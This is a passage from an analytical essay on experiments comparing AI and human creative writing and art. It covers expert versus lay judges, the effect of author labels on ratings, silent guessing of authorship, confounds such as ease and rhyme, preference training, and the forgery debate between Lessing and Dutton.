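A study of Japanese fiction found no such clear preference for human writing. Asano and Bastos gave 58 participants the openings of the 25 stories, by professional and amateur writers, each with four possible endings. The story's author wrote one ending, ChatGPT-4 wrote one from the opening alone and another from detailed instructions, and the author and ChatGPT-4 wrote the fourth together. In July and August 2024, the participants ranked the four endings of each story without knowing where they came from. An ending got 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, so a participant who ranked at random would give each type of ending about 137.5 points across the 25 stories.

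| Ending | Average total | Average place out of four |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and author together | 145.0 | 2.40 |
| Author alone | 139.6 | 2.47 |
| ChatGPT-4, detailed instructions | 134.6 | 2.54 |
| ChatGPT-4, opening only | 130.7 | 2.59 |

The differences were tiny, and the only clearly significant one was between the joint endings and those ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone. Asano and Bastos could not reliably separate the authors' own endings from those ChatGPT-4 wrote with detailed instructions. By contrast, the American experts chose the human passage almost three times out of four when the models had detailed instructions.

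Several differences between the studies could explain this. ChatGPT-4 was continuing a story whose human author had already supplied the characters, setting and tone. Some of the authors were amateurs. The participants may have been less expert than the American judges, since only 62 per cent reported relevant qualifications or active involvement in fiction or creative writing. They also read quickly, taking between 60 and 150 minutes to rank all 100 endings, which is at most a minute and a half per ending, including any time spent on the openings.

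Asano and Bastos put more emphasis on the spread of the scores. Participants disagreed most about the authors' own endings, which some ranked highly across the 25 stories and others ranked poorly, and least about the joint endings. Asano and Bastos therefore suggest that AI makes writing more consistent without making it better on average. They also conclude that the joint endings were the least original, but this is based on two discussion groups with seven participants in all, because the ranking task did not cover originality.

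### Why experts agree with one another

On quality, the American experts' kappa rose from 0.41 for the prompted pairs to 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, while that of ordinary readers stayed close to 0.1. As a group, though, the ordinary readers were fairly consistent. Suppose that two separate panels of n judges each rate the same pairs. The correlation between the two panels' averages should be about

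r = n × kappa / (1 + (n − 1) × kappa).

For the prompted pairs, this gives 0.62 for panels of 19 ordinary readers and 0.68 for panels of three experts. Another 19 ordinary readers would therefore have favoured much the same AI passages as the first 19. About eight ordinary readers together are as consistent as one expert. So the two groups' different verdicts on prompted AI writing reflect a difference in taste, not just carelessness among the ordinary readers.

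Carelessness may still account for some of the difference in kappa. Experts received $75 for every ten quality comparisons, while ordinary readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people take three or four minutes to read two 450-word passages, so an ordinary reader could have skimmed both and stayed in the study. Paying some ordinary readers as much as the experts would show how much of the difference comes from effort.

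Experts may notice things that other people miss, and their explanations give this some support. Experts wrote an average of 126 words to justify a choice, compared with 79 for ordinary readers, and more often pointed to particular lines. They also tended to pick out the same lines, as they did with the noodle and the tarot cards. Ordinary readers more often said that a passage flowed well or was easy to follow. One of them asked why the sentences were so unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for very long sentences.

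It takes experience to notice a cliché, because a phrase becomes one through overuse and nothing in the phrase itself reveals this. A person who reads three novels a year may find a comparison between grief and a heavy blanket fresh and moving, while someone who has marked hundreds of student stories has seen it many times. The second reader knows something about the phrase that the first does not, but that doesn't mean the first is wrong to be moved.

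But experts could also agree because they have learned the same rules. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who identified two slogans that have dominated American writing programmes, "Show, don't tell" and later "Find your voice". The experts' explanations often sound like these slogans. One preferred a human imitation of Díaz because it shows rather than tells, unlike the AI's version, and others praised the fine-tuned passages for their distinctive voices. These are reasonable things to value, but not the only ones. George Eliot tells readers at length what her characters feel and why, and a panel with these preferences might well mark her down.

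Some of the writers made similar criticisms of their own training. In interviews after the experiment, one said that students arrive at these programmes having read all the same books. Another thought that the programmes make writing more uniform, much as AI does. The experts were also all between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States. The Japanese participants had a wider range of ages and occupations, and they disagreed more about human writing than about anything else they read. We would expect this if the Americans agreed partly because of their shared schooling, but Asano and Bastos do not report a kappa that would allow a direct comparison.

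Marco and colleagues tried to identify what different readers care about, using data from five earlier studies that covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone changes. For each reader, they then trained a program to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, based on how the stories differed on these features, and recorded which features helped most. The readers fell into two groups. Readability and richness of language mattered most to the first group, who were mostly non-experts, while the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and changes in emotion mattered more to the second, who were mostly experts.

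This fits the explanations that the American judges gave, but none of the five studies gave the same stories to experts and non-experts, which is a serious weakness in the evidence. The 13 critics and professional writers read Pron's synopses, the New Yorker stories and the competing AI work, while the 78 non-experts read different material, including synopses by a much smaller language model. The two groups might therefore differ because of what they read. The method also identifies features that help predict a reader's choices, which are not necessarily the features the reader cares about. If a critic nearly always prefers Pron to GPT-4, any feature that distinguishes Pron's writing from GPT-4's will seem important to that critic, even if the critic never noticed it.

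Two experiments would help separate perception from schooling. In the first, experts with very different backgrounds, such as critics, successful genre novelists and Japanese editors who read English fiction, would judge the pairs from the American study. If they agreed with the American experts about as much as the Americans agreed with one another, shared schooling would be a poor explanation for the agreement. In the second, researchers would plant faults that do not depend on taste, such as a character who sits down twice without getting up, and test whether experts caught more of them than ordinary readers who were paid the same. If the experts caught many more, they would be showing finer perception. If both groups caught the same number, the experts' agreement about quality would look more like shared preferences.

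## How much does knowing or guessing the author change the verdict?

People usually rate the same text or picture lower when they believe an AI made it. To measure this label effect, researchers show everyone the same work and tell a random group that a human made it and the rest that an AI did. Any difference in ratings beyond chance must come from the label. Such an experiment cannot show how good AI work is, as the management researcher Manav Raj told Dolan for *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026).

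In most blind comparisons, a few unusually good or bad works can decide the result. Label experiments avoid this weakness because an excellent story gets higher ratings under both labels and so favours neither label.

Some researchers have each reader rate the same text twice. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants rated a text, were told what percentage of it AI had supposedly written or edited, and then answered the same questions again. This keeps differences between readers from affecting the comparison, but participants can easily see what the experiment is about and may lower their ratings because they think they are supposed to.

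### Sixteen attempts at one effect

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports by far the largest set of label experiments on creative writing. The 16 experiments ran between March 2023 and June 2024 with about 27,000 participants, and the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. In the first experiment, 1,342 Americans each read a ChatGPT poem about impermanence, regret or memory. The researchers told some of them that a poet had written it and the others that ChatGPT had.

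Most of the later experiments tried to find conditions in which the effect would shrink or disappear. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes each attempt:

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Asked readers to judge objective quality and coherence instead of artistry | No reliable change |
| Had readers first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities | No reliable change |
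| Made the characters aliens | Smaller effect on creativity and enjoyment in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger effect in one experiment, but not in two repeats |
| Described the story as a person's work with AI help | Ratings about as low as for AI alone |

With this many attempts, a few would probably appear to work by chance. The results for aliens and for the named AI look like examples, since neither appeared again when the researchers repeated the tests.

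ChatGPT wrote the texts in the first 15 experiments, so the AI label might have lowered their appeal only because it drew attention to weak writing. The last experiment tested this with five human stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022. Among 1,572 readers, the AI label and a label describing a human writer using AI each lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points.

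Raj and colleagues think the label works by making writing seem less authentic. In every experiment that measured authenticity, differences in how authentic readers found the text could statistically account for the label effect. But "authentic" may mean nearly the same thing as "human-made". Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT wrote a poem about regret can hardly call it authentic, however good they think it is.

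### Reversing the labels

Haverals and Martin tested how author labels affect readers' choices between Queneau's and GPT-4's versions of the bus incident. Of their 556 participants, one group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
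| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels, so that GPT-4's work was labelled human instead of AI, raised its share among people by 13.7 percentage points. Either label alone therefore moved the result only about 7 points from the blind figure.

Averaged over the two labelled groups, people chose the version labelled as human-written 57 per cent of the time and the version GPT-4 wrote 55 per cent of the time, so the label affected their choices slightly more than the true author did. People also decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, which suggests that some used them as a shortcut.

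Part of the effect may come from respect for a published author, because the human label named Queneau and his translator. Haverals and Martin tested the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" only on AI models, which still preferred the human label. The models' choices shifted by 34.3 points when the labels were reversed, two and a half times as much as people's, so anyone who uses AI models as judges should hide the author from them too.

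In one of the thirty styles, the lipogram, the writer must avoid the letter "e". Queneau's translator did, while GPT-4 used it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when it was labeled as AI, and six of 33 chose it when it was labeled as human. Haverals and Martin suggest that people judged by the rule because they could check it. That is plausible, but the difference between such small groups could easily be chance, especially in one style picked out from thirty.

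### Labels change some judgements more than others

For pictures, the effect of an author label depends heavily on the question asked. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six experiments with 2,965 people between 2017 and 2023. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures, half randomly labelled as human-made and half as AI-made. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, ran a similar test with 149 people and 30 pictures, all actually made by AI. The table gives the effect size (d) for each question. The two studies calculate d differently, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

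| Question | Horton and colleagues | Bellaiche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.21 | – |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Beauty | – | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.36 | – |
| Profundity | – | 0.47 |
| Skill | 0.48 | – |
| Monetary worth | 0.57 | 0.61 |

In both studies, the label had a small effect on how much people liked a picture and a much larger effect on how much they thought it was worth. Labels should therefore bias answers to "Which do you like more?" less than answers to questions about skill or depth.

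Seeing both labels also strengthens the effect. In Horton and colleagues' second experiment, each person saw only one kind of presentation. People who saw AI labels on every picture still gave lower ratings for skill and price than people who saw no labels, but ratings of colour and complexity did not differ significantly. In a later experiment, a painting with a human label scored 4.85 out of 7 for creativity when it followed one labelled AI, and 4.62 when it followed one labelled human. Some of the gap in side-by-side tests therefore comes from people rating the human work higher, as well as rating the AI work lower. Haverals and Martin showed both labels in every pair, so their 13.7 points may overstate the effect of a label on a story read on its own.

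### Lower ratings, but the same price

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether the author label changes what people do as well as what they say. In December 2024, 654 Americans began reading a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. Abel and Johnson let half of the readers believe Brown had written it and told the other half that ChatGPT had.

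They then stopped the story partway through and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it. Readers had a reason to answer honestly because a computer drew a price at random, and they got the ending at that price only if they had offered at least as much.

The AI label lowered readers' ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. But readers offered almost the same amount of money under either label (a difference of 0.2 cents) and almost the same amount of working time, and they spent about as long reading. Even the roughly 37 per cent who said they would pay more, or would have paid more, for human writing offered about the same under either label.

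This is weaker evidence than it seems of a gap between what readers say and what they do. In the same data, readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the rating should lower the offer by only about 1.3 cents. The published p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2 cents on the payment, so the study could easily have failed to detect a drop that size. It does show that the AI label did not put many people off. But these readers were already halfway through a story and may have overlooked the label because they wanted to know how it ended, a reason that people choosing a book in a shop don't have.

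Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that the author label had no reliable effect even on ratings. They gave each of 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author named.

These results do not contradict the larger study. A drop of 6.2 per cent from 4.72 would be 0.29 points, and Todasco and Cesare's data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.64 points to a rise of about 0.24. Reliably detecting a 0.29-point drop would take roughly 370 people per label, and they had about 80. They say their study was too small to detect small effects.

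The label did have a very large effect on how long people thought the writing had taken. The typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 with the AI label. Readers who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more, but they may have assumed that a story they enjoyed must have taken a long time.

Labels may matter even less in everyday reading. Of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author a few minutes earlier, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

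### Are blind tests really blind?

People still wonder who made a work when the label is removed. Porter and Machery found that readers often took AI poems for human work. Read combines this finding with the label effect and concludes that people in a blind test guess the author from the style, then prefer the text they think is human. On this view, they are really answering the question "which one sounds more like an L.L.M.?", and they prefer the AI text because they answer it wrongly.

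Merely mentioning AI can change people's ratings. In Horton and colleagues' second experiment, one group learned that some of the pictures were by AI, but not which ones. They rated the pictures, half of which were by people, as less skilful than did a group who heard nothing about AI. The drop was nearly as clear as when every picture had an AI label. People taking the New York Times quiz and Scott Alexander's picture test were also told that AI was involved, so suspicion may have affected their answers.

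Suspicion alone doesn't favour either side, though, if it falls equally on AI and human work. Guessing helps the AI only if people take AI works to be human more often than they take human works to be human. If a silent guess affects a rating as much as a label does, then

AI's lead from guessing = L × (a − h),

where L is the label effect, a is the share of AI works that people take to be human, and h is the share of human works that they take to be human.

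In Porter and Machery's blind group, readers took 61 per cent of the AI poems and 55 per cent of the human poems to be human, according to Chen and colleagues. Readers who were told that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher out of 7 than readers who were told an AI had, so the label effect, L, was 0.81. Guessing would therefore give the AI poems a lead of (0.61 − 0.55) × 0.81, or about 0.05 points. Their actual lead was 1.12 points. For silent guessing to explain all of it, the label effect would have to be about 19 points, which is more than a seven-point scale allows.

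So even if Read is right about how individual readers choose, guessing the author explains very little of the best-known result in favour of AI poetry. With Alexander's pictures, guessing should have worked against the AI. People took 42 per cent of the AI pictures to be human, compared with 63 per cent of the human ones, but still chose AI pictures as favourites slightly more often than the proportion of AI pictures in the test would predict.

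Haverals and Martin's three groups provide another check. The blind group's result should have been close to the reversed-label group's 61.5 per cent if most people had assumed GPT-4's version was Queneau's, and close to 47.8 per cent if most had recognized it as AI. It was 55.3 per cent, within a point of the midpoint. Either these people weren't guessing, or their guesses roughly cancelled out. The margin of error is about 4 points, so a modest effect of guessing is still possible. This group had also seen no mention of AI, so it is a poor guide to the newspaper quiz. But if labels affect quiz readers similarly, about four in five of them would have had to mistake Claude's passage for the human one to turn an even split into 54 per cent for Claude.

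### Does belief cause liking, or liking belief?

Alexander's test showed that people tend to think a person made the work they like best. Chen and colleagues estimated this link at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how human each picture looked to other people and how often each reader answered "human". The link appeared for all 50 pictures. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, readers gave poems an average score of 2.4 for making sense when they thought a person had written them, and 1.3 when they thought an AI had.

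The Czech study acknowledges that it cannot tell whether a reader's belief about who wrote a poem or their liking for it comes first. For judgments of whether a poem makes sense, the reaction probably comes first, since a reader baffled by a poem has an obvious reason to suspect a machine wrote it.

Asking people to rate a poem before they guess its author does not rule out that a suspicion about the author affected the rating. Porter and Machery's blind group rated each poem first, and each extra point for quality made a "human" guess 11.5 percentage points more likely. But readers could have formed a suspicion in the first line and rated the poem accordingly. People may also want their two answers to be consistent. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that randomized whether people rated pictures or guessed their origin first, and the order made no difference.

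Some evidence does favour Read. Among Alexander's readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, the link between favourites and "human" guesses was 24.8 points, compared with 16.6 among those with the highest. If belief drives liking, it should matter most to people who dislike AI art. Still, two-thirds of the link remained among people who admire AI art, who have less reason to mark a picture down for being machine-made. (They may still value human authorship, which the survey did not ask about.)

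*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) studied non-fiction such as news, student essays and answers to questions. Its judges generally preferred human text when they could clearly identify it and otherwise tended to favour the machine's, as Read would expect. But the judges may have identified human answers by a specific or surprising detail, and preferred them for that detail rather than for their author.

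### How to test for silent guessing

If Read is right, AI should do best in pairs where people mistake its work for human, and worst where they recognize it. Much of its lead should disappear among people who have no idea who wrote what. Tastes should also keep moving away from whatever sounds like AI, perhaps towards run-on sentences.

To test the first two predictions, researchers could ask for a guess after each choice, with "no idea" as an option, and fit the model

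log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βg,

where P is the chance that a reader chooses the AI text. The guess, g, is 1 if the reader thinks the AI text is the human one, −1 if the reader identifies it correctly, and 0 for no idea. Then β measures the pull of the guess and α measures the preference that remains without it. If silent guessing explains the AI's whole lead, α should be zero.

As an example, Haverals and Martin's labels can stand in for guesses. Their figures give an α of 0.19 and a β of 0.28. That α corresponds to choosing the AI text 54.7 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 keeps a small lead once the labels cancel out.

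The model has a serious flaw when it uses real guesses. If people guess "human" because they like a text, g partly reflects how much they like it, so adjusting for g removes some of the preference that the researchers want to measure. This would make Read's argument look stronger than it is. Researchers could partly avoid the problem by taking the guesses from a separate group of people, as van Hees and colleagues did with pictures. Their results went against Read.

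A better test would change readers' guesses about authorship without changing the texts. For example, researchers could tell half of the readers, truthfully, that nearly all of ChatGPT's poems in Porter and Machery's study rhyme in regular stanzas, and tell the other half something irrelevant. If the first half guessed better and also liked the AI poems less, belief about authorship would probably be affecting taste. If they liked the poems just as much despite guessing better, that would count against Read's argument. The hint might also lower readers' opinion of rhyme itself, so the test should include some rhyming human poems labeled with their authors' names.

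Chen and colleagues propose testing the opposite explanation, that people use their pleasure as evidence of a human author. Psychologists have found that a good mood makes people more satisfied with their lives, unless something reminds them where the mood came from. If a similar reminder about the source of their pleasure weakened the link between liking a work and calling it human, that would suggest people had been using pleasure as evidence. Read's explanation predicts that the reminder would make little difference to that link.

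### Is the label effect a bias?

It seems unfair to rate the same story differently depending on whether it is labeled as human or AI work. Philosophers debated the same issue with forgeries long before AI could write stories. In 1937 the critic Abraham Bredius declared *The Disciples at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer. Han van Meegeren later confessed to painting it, and its reputation collapsed although the painting had not changed.

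Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that the fake Vermeer lost no aesthetic value when Han van Meegeren confessed to painting it. Its composition and colours had not changed, so if they were beautiful before the confession, they were beautiful afterwards. Lessing agreed that the forgery lacked an important quality, originality, because Vermeer had found a new way of painting in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren had only copied it in the twentieth. But he thought this was a matter of art history and did not make the picture any less beautiful.

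Denis Dutton replied in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that we value art partly as an achievement, so we have to know what the artist did. He imagined two people listening to a recording of Liszt's piano music. One praises the pianist's speed and control, and the other reveals that engineers sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but the first listener was praising a feat that no pianist had performed. Dutton considers every work of art a performance in this sense, because someone solves problems with limited means. He argues that a forgery misleads us about what its maker achieved, and that correcting this mistake is part of judging the work properly.

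Label experiments suggest many people share Dutton's attitude, at least in part. Labels have the largest effects on ratings of skill, profundity and worth, which depend on what the maker did, and smaller effects on ratings of liking and beauty. Bellaiche and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people preferred artworks labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. These results don't show that people are right to judge this way, and a defender of Lessing could say they are confusing admiration for the artist with the quality of the work.

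But some label effects are mistakes on either view. Horton and colleagues' viewers rated pictures as less bright, by 0.08 points out of 7, when they had an AI label. Who or what made a picture doesn't change its brightness, and Dutton's argument doesn't imply that it does. Haverals and Martin found a clearer case among AI models. In some comparisons, a model's explanations discussed how well the texts followed a formal rule both before and after the labels were reversed. In 30 per cent of these, the reversal changed which text the argument favoured.

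Lessing's argument supports blind tests. If only the words or the picture count, information about the author can only distort the verdict, and researchers should also try to remove the influence of judges' unspoken guesses about who made the work. Dutton's argument supports telling judges who made the work, as long as the information is true and complete enough to show what the maker achieved. The label "AI-generated" is too vague for this, because judges would need to know how much selection and revision went into the AI work and whether the human author had a month or 50 minutes.

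The two views can lead to different winners. GPT-4's versions of the bus incident beat Queneau's when nobody knew who wrote them (55.3 per cent for GPT-4), but not when the labels were correct (47.8 per cent). Someone who agrees with Lessing should count the blind result, while Dutton's view gives more reason to look at the result with correct labels.

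## Does being preferred mean being better?

Even a perfectly blind test, in which nobody guesses who made what, shows only which works people liked. Liking is some evidence of quality, because people usually enjoy a gripping story more than a dull one. But they may also like a work because it is easy to read or free of spelling mistakes. If the AI works in a test have more of such a feature than the human works, the feature is a confound, and the results don't show whether readers preferred the AI works because they were better or just because of that feature.

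Asking readers how deep a work is, as well as how much they like it, does not solve this. Porter and Machery's readers also rated ChatGPT's poems higher for profundity and meaning, after a single reading. A likely reason is the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of a work influences the score for each separate quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal writing, discusses this effect.

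### What readers may be responding to

Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems partly because they were easier. Davis agrees, noting that ChatGPT uses a much simpler vocabulary than the poets and that its poems contain no literary or historical allusions. Wageman was also drawn to the easier writing in the newspaper quiz. The AI passages "went down easy", while McCarthy's line "As well ask men what they think of stone" was an obstacle because nobody talks like that.

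The evidence that people prefer simpler prose is more mixed. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of AI stories. The longer the sentences in a reasoning model's story were relative to the other story's, the less people tended to prefer it (r = −0.59). But in one of the datasets that Marco and colleagues analysed, business students chose a small model's film synopses over human ones 57.6 per cent of the time, although the AI synopses had longer sentences with more subordinate clauses. The AI synopses scored as easier to read on a formula based on syllables, so short words may matter more than short sentences, at least for synopses.

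Researchers could hold ease of reading constant by asking the model and the human writers for a plain and a demanding version of the same scene, then comparing only versions of the same type. If the AI's lead disappeared, ease would probably explain why it had been preferred. But this would not show that ease is a defect. In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, the poetry professor Lisa Russ Spaar points out that Robert Frost's "Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening" uses simple language and still has several layers of meaning.

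AI stories also tend to explain themselves. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, took 10,272 human stories from published anthologies and had five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write stories from the same premises. The narrator commented on the theme in 77 per cent of the AI stories and 52 per cent of the human ones. (Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models that wrote the stories, also did the classifying, but it agreed well with people on a sample.)

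Ordinary readers may like AI writing that makes its theme obvious, while expert judges seem to dislike it. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts like AI poems because they communicate a theme less ambiguously. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), which compared AI stories with stories from The New Yorker, experts' reasons for rejecting an ending included forced statements of theme and moralizing conclusions.

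Researchers could test how much readers like having a poem's theme explained, regardless of who wrote it, by changing one line. For example, adding "and so she feeds us still" to the invented poem about a dead mother's freezer full of labelled soup would state its theme outright. Researchers could show some readers the poem with that line and others the poem without it, then compare how much each group liked it. They could do the same with an AI poem that ends on a moral, showing it with and without the moral.

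Rhyme is harder to separate from authorship. Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems in Porter and Machery's study have simple, regular rhymes and few of the human poems do, so statistical adjustment helps little. Rhyme is a plausible reason for the AI's lead, but no experiment on these poems has varied rhyme alone. Read quotes a poetry teacher who wrote that people want poems to rhyme "so bad". Spaar adds that people who read silently may miss a poem's music. End rhymes are visible on the page, but the rhythm of a line by Whitman is easier to hear than to see.

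A fairer test would compare ChatGPT's rhymed stanzas with rhymed poems by A. E. Housman or Edna St. Vincent Millay, and its free verse with Whitman's. Porter and Machery's collection already contains one matched set, five sonnets by Shakespeare and five imitations, but Shakespeare's English is hard for modern readers, so difficulty could still affect which poems they prefer. Having the same actor record all the poems would help people hear their music.

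Length is the easiest confound to control, and giving both sides the same narrow word limit from the start is better than correcting length afterwards. The models in *Art or Artifice?* tended to write stories 20 to 50 per cent shorter than requested, so the researchers had them expand each story until it was within 200 words of the human one, which may have added padding.

Length may not matter much within a narrow range. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compared stories by two versions of a small model and found no significant difference in win rate between the longer and shorter stories (z = −1.01). But with 500 comparisons, the margin of error is probably about nine percentage points, so a modest length bias is still possible.

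The evidence on polish comes from outside creative writing. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compared ten pairs of human and AI texts. In the three pairs where readers rated the AI text higher, the human text was informal, with typos and incomplete sentences. Having a proofreader correct both texts in every pair would remove this advantage at little cost.

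*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tries to control for several confounds in a collection of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, both texts in a pair have correct grammar, accurate facts and similar lengths. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours, then scored texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The collection includes a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes close calls, so taste looks more uniform than it is.

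### Training on people's choices

Developers train chat models on people's choices between answers, and people make the same kind of choice in a paired blind test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. The process starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

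1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the base model on them. One example of the kind of prompt involved asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal.
2. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. A second model, called a reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted these rankings.
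3. The first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

As with the strengths that Grötschla and colleagues estimated for music generators, the gap between two answers' scores gives the chance that a person prefers one to the other. A win rate in a blind test is an average of these chances, so training that raises a model's scores should also raise its win rate against any fixed set of rivals, as long as the test's judges have similar tastes to the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it came from, 85 per cent of the time. People who hadn't contributed to the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the contractors did. Read therefore calls quizzes like the newspaper's "games that L.L.M.s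 are designed to excel at".

Training a model to be chosen makes a win weaker evidence of quality, because the model will often be chosen even when its work is worse. Suppose an AI passage would win 80 per cent of the time if it were better than its rival and 30 per cent of the time if it were worse. A win then multiplies the odds that it is better by 80/30, or about 2.7. If training makes the passage more appealing but no better, and the two figures rise to 90 and 60 per cent, a win multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

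Training on people's preferences seems to favour some things that have little to do with quality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that people tend to choose answers that are more likely under a base model, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would also learn this preference for conventional answers. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found that 11 words, including "Elias" and "Elara", occurred in 88.3 per cent of 20,000 stories by four models. These words are rare in published literature and in the text used to train base models, but they appear in the data on people's preferences.

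But people don't always choose the most predictable text. *XTC* (2026) tested a method that stops a model from using its most likely next words when it has other good options. Judges found the resulting stories more creative than the model's normal ones in 62.3 per cent of comparisons, and rated them higher for general quality. Less predictable text isn't always better, though. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that human writing is less predictable than a model's most likely output, but that text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

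Training on preferences can also improve quality, since people often choose an answer because it is better. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. Fine-tuning on novels also gives a reason to doubt that readers prefer AI writing only because of preference training. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe GPT-4o's default prose as safe and rather polite, and attribute this to its training. After fine-tuning on Tulathimutte's books, its prose became ribald and somewhat profane. Ordinary readers chose GPT-4o's passages for quality slightly more often after fine-tuning, but they should have chosen them less often if they had only been responding to the polite default style.

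A direct test would use two versions of one model, saved before and after preference training. Both would write stories to the same briefs, and ordinary readers and experts would compare each version's stories with the same human stories. If the training raised the model's win rate among ordinary readers but not among experts, it probably taught the model to please readers but not to write better. If it raised both win rates, the usual objection to preference tests would be much weaker.

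### Richards's unsigned poems

People liked easy verse long before chatbots existed. In the 1920s, I. A. Richards gave his Cambridge students unsigned poems and collected their written comments, which he published in *Practical Criticism* (1929). Orwell's summary quotes several. One student said that the sonnet by John Donne would make a good hymn, and another could find "no other reaction except disgust". One called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins "the worst poem I have ever read", and another dismissed it with "Pish-posh!" Many sneered at D. H. Lawrence's "Piano". But a sentimental ballad by the army chaplain known as Woodbine Willie did quite well, and one student compared Alfred Noyes to Keats.

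Orwell concluded that many people who call themselves lovers of poetry cannot tell a good poem from a bad one. He also suspected that most of the students would have worshipped the Donne sonnet if they had seen his name, since Donne's reputation was then at its height. If he was right, removing the names exposed bad judgement that deference would have hidden. Richards himself largely blamed the readers. He found that many had failed to understand the plain sense of a poem or fallen back on stock emotional responses, and he wanted better teaching.

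A commenter on Read's article gives the opposite interpretation, that removing the names destroyed the conditions in which real judgement is possible. The commenter attributes this view to Richards's later work but cites no passage. A reader who knows the author's name can tell when a poem was written, what beliefs the poet took for granted and whether a strange phrase is likely to be deliberate. The name also gives the reader a reason to persist. Wageman finished Cormac McCarthy's *The Passenger* despite long stretches of confusion, and would have given up on it if an AI had written it.

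Both readings are probably partly right. The students had about a week with the poems, so haste is a poor excuse, and knowing Donne's name does not explain what his sonnet means. But some of the missing information could have helped. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which background information about an artwork increased non-experts' understanding and interest more than their pleasure.

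A modern version of the experiment could separate the effects of prestige and context. One group would read the Donne sonnet unsigned, a second would read it with a note on its date and religious ideas but no name, and a third would read it with only the name. If the note raised ratings as much as the name did, the students had mainly lacked context. If only the name raised them, Orwell's suspicion about deference would look right. Adding an AI poem with an equally helpful note would show whether closer reading raises its ratings too.

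### Who decides which poem is better?

Calling Richards's students wrong assumes that Donne's sonnet is better than Noyes's poem, and philosophers disagree about what would make that true. One view is that the better work is the one that informed people enjoy more. John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) similarly ranked any two pleasures by the choices of people who had experienced both. On this view, Porter and Machery's result shows little, because most of their readers hardly ever read poetry, but ChatGPT's poems would be better if people who knew both kinds of poem well still preferred them.

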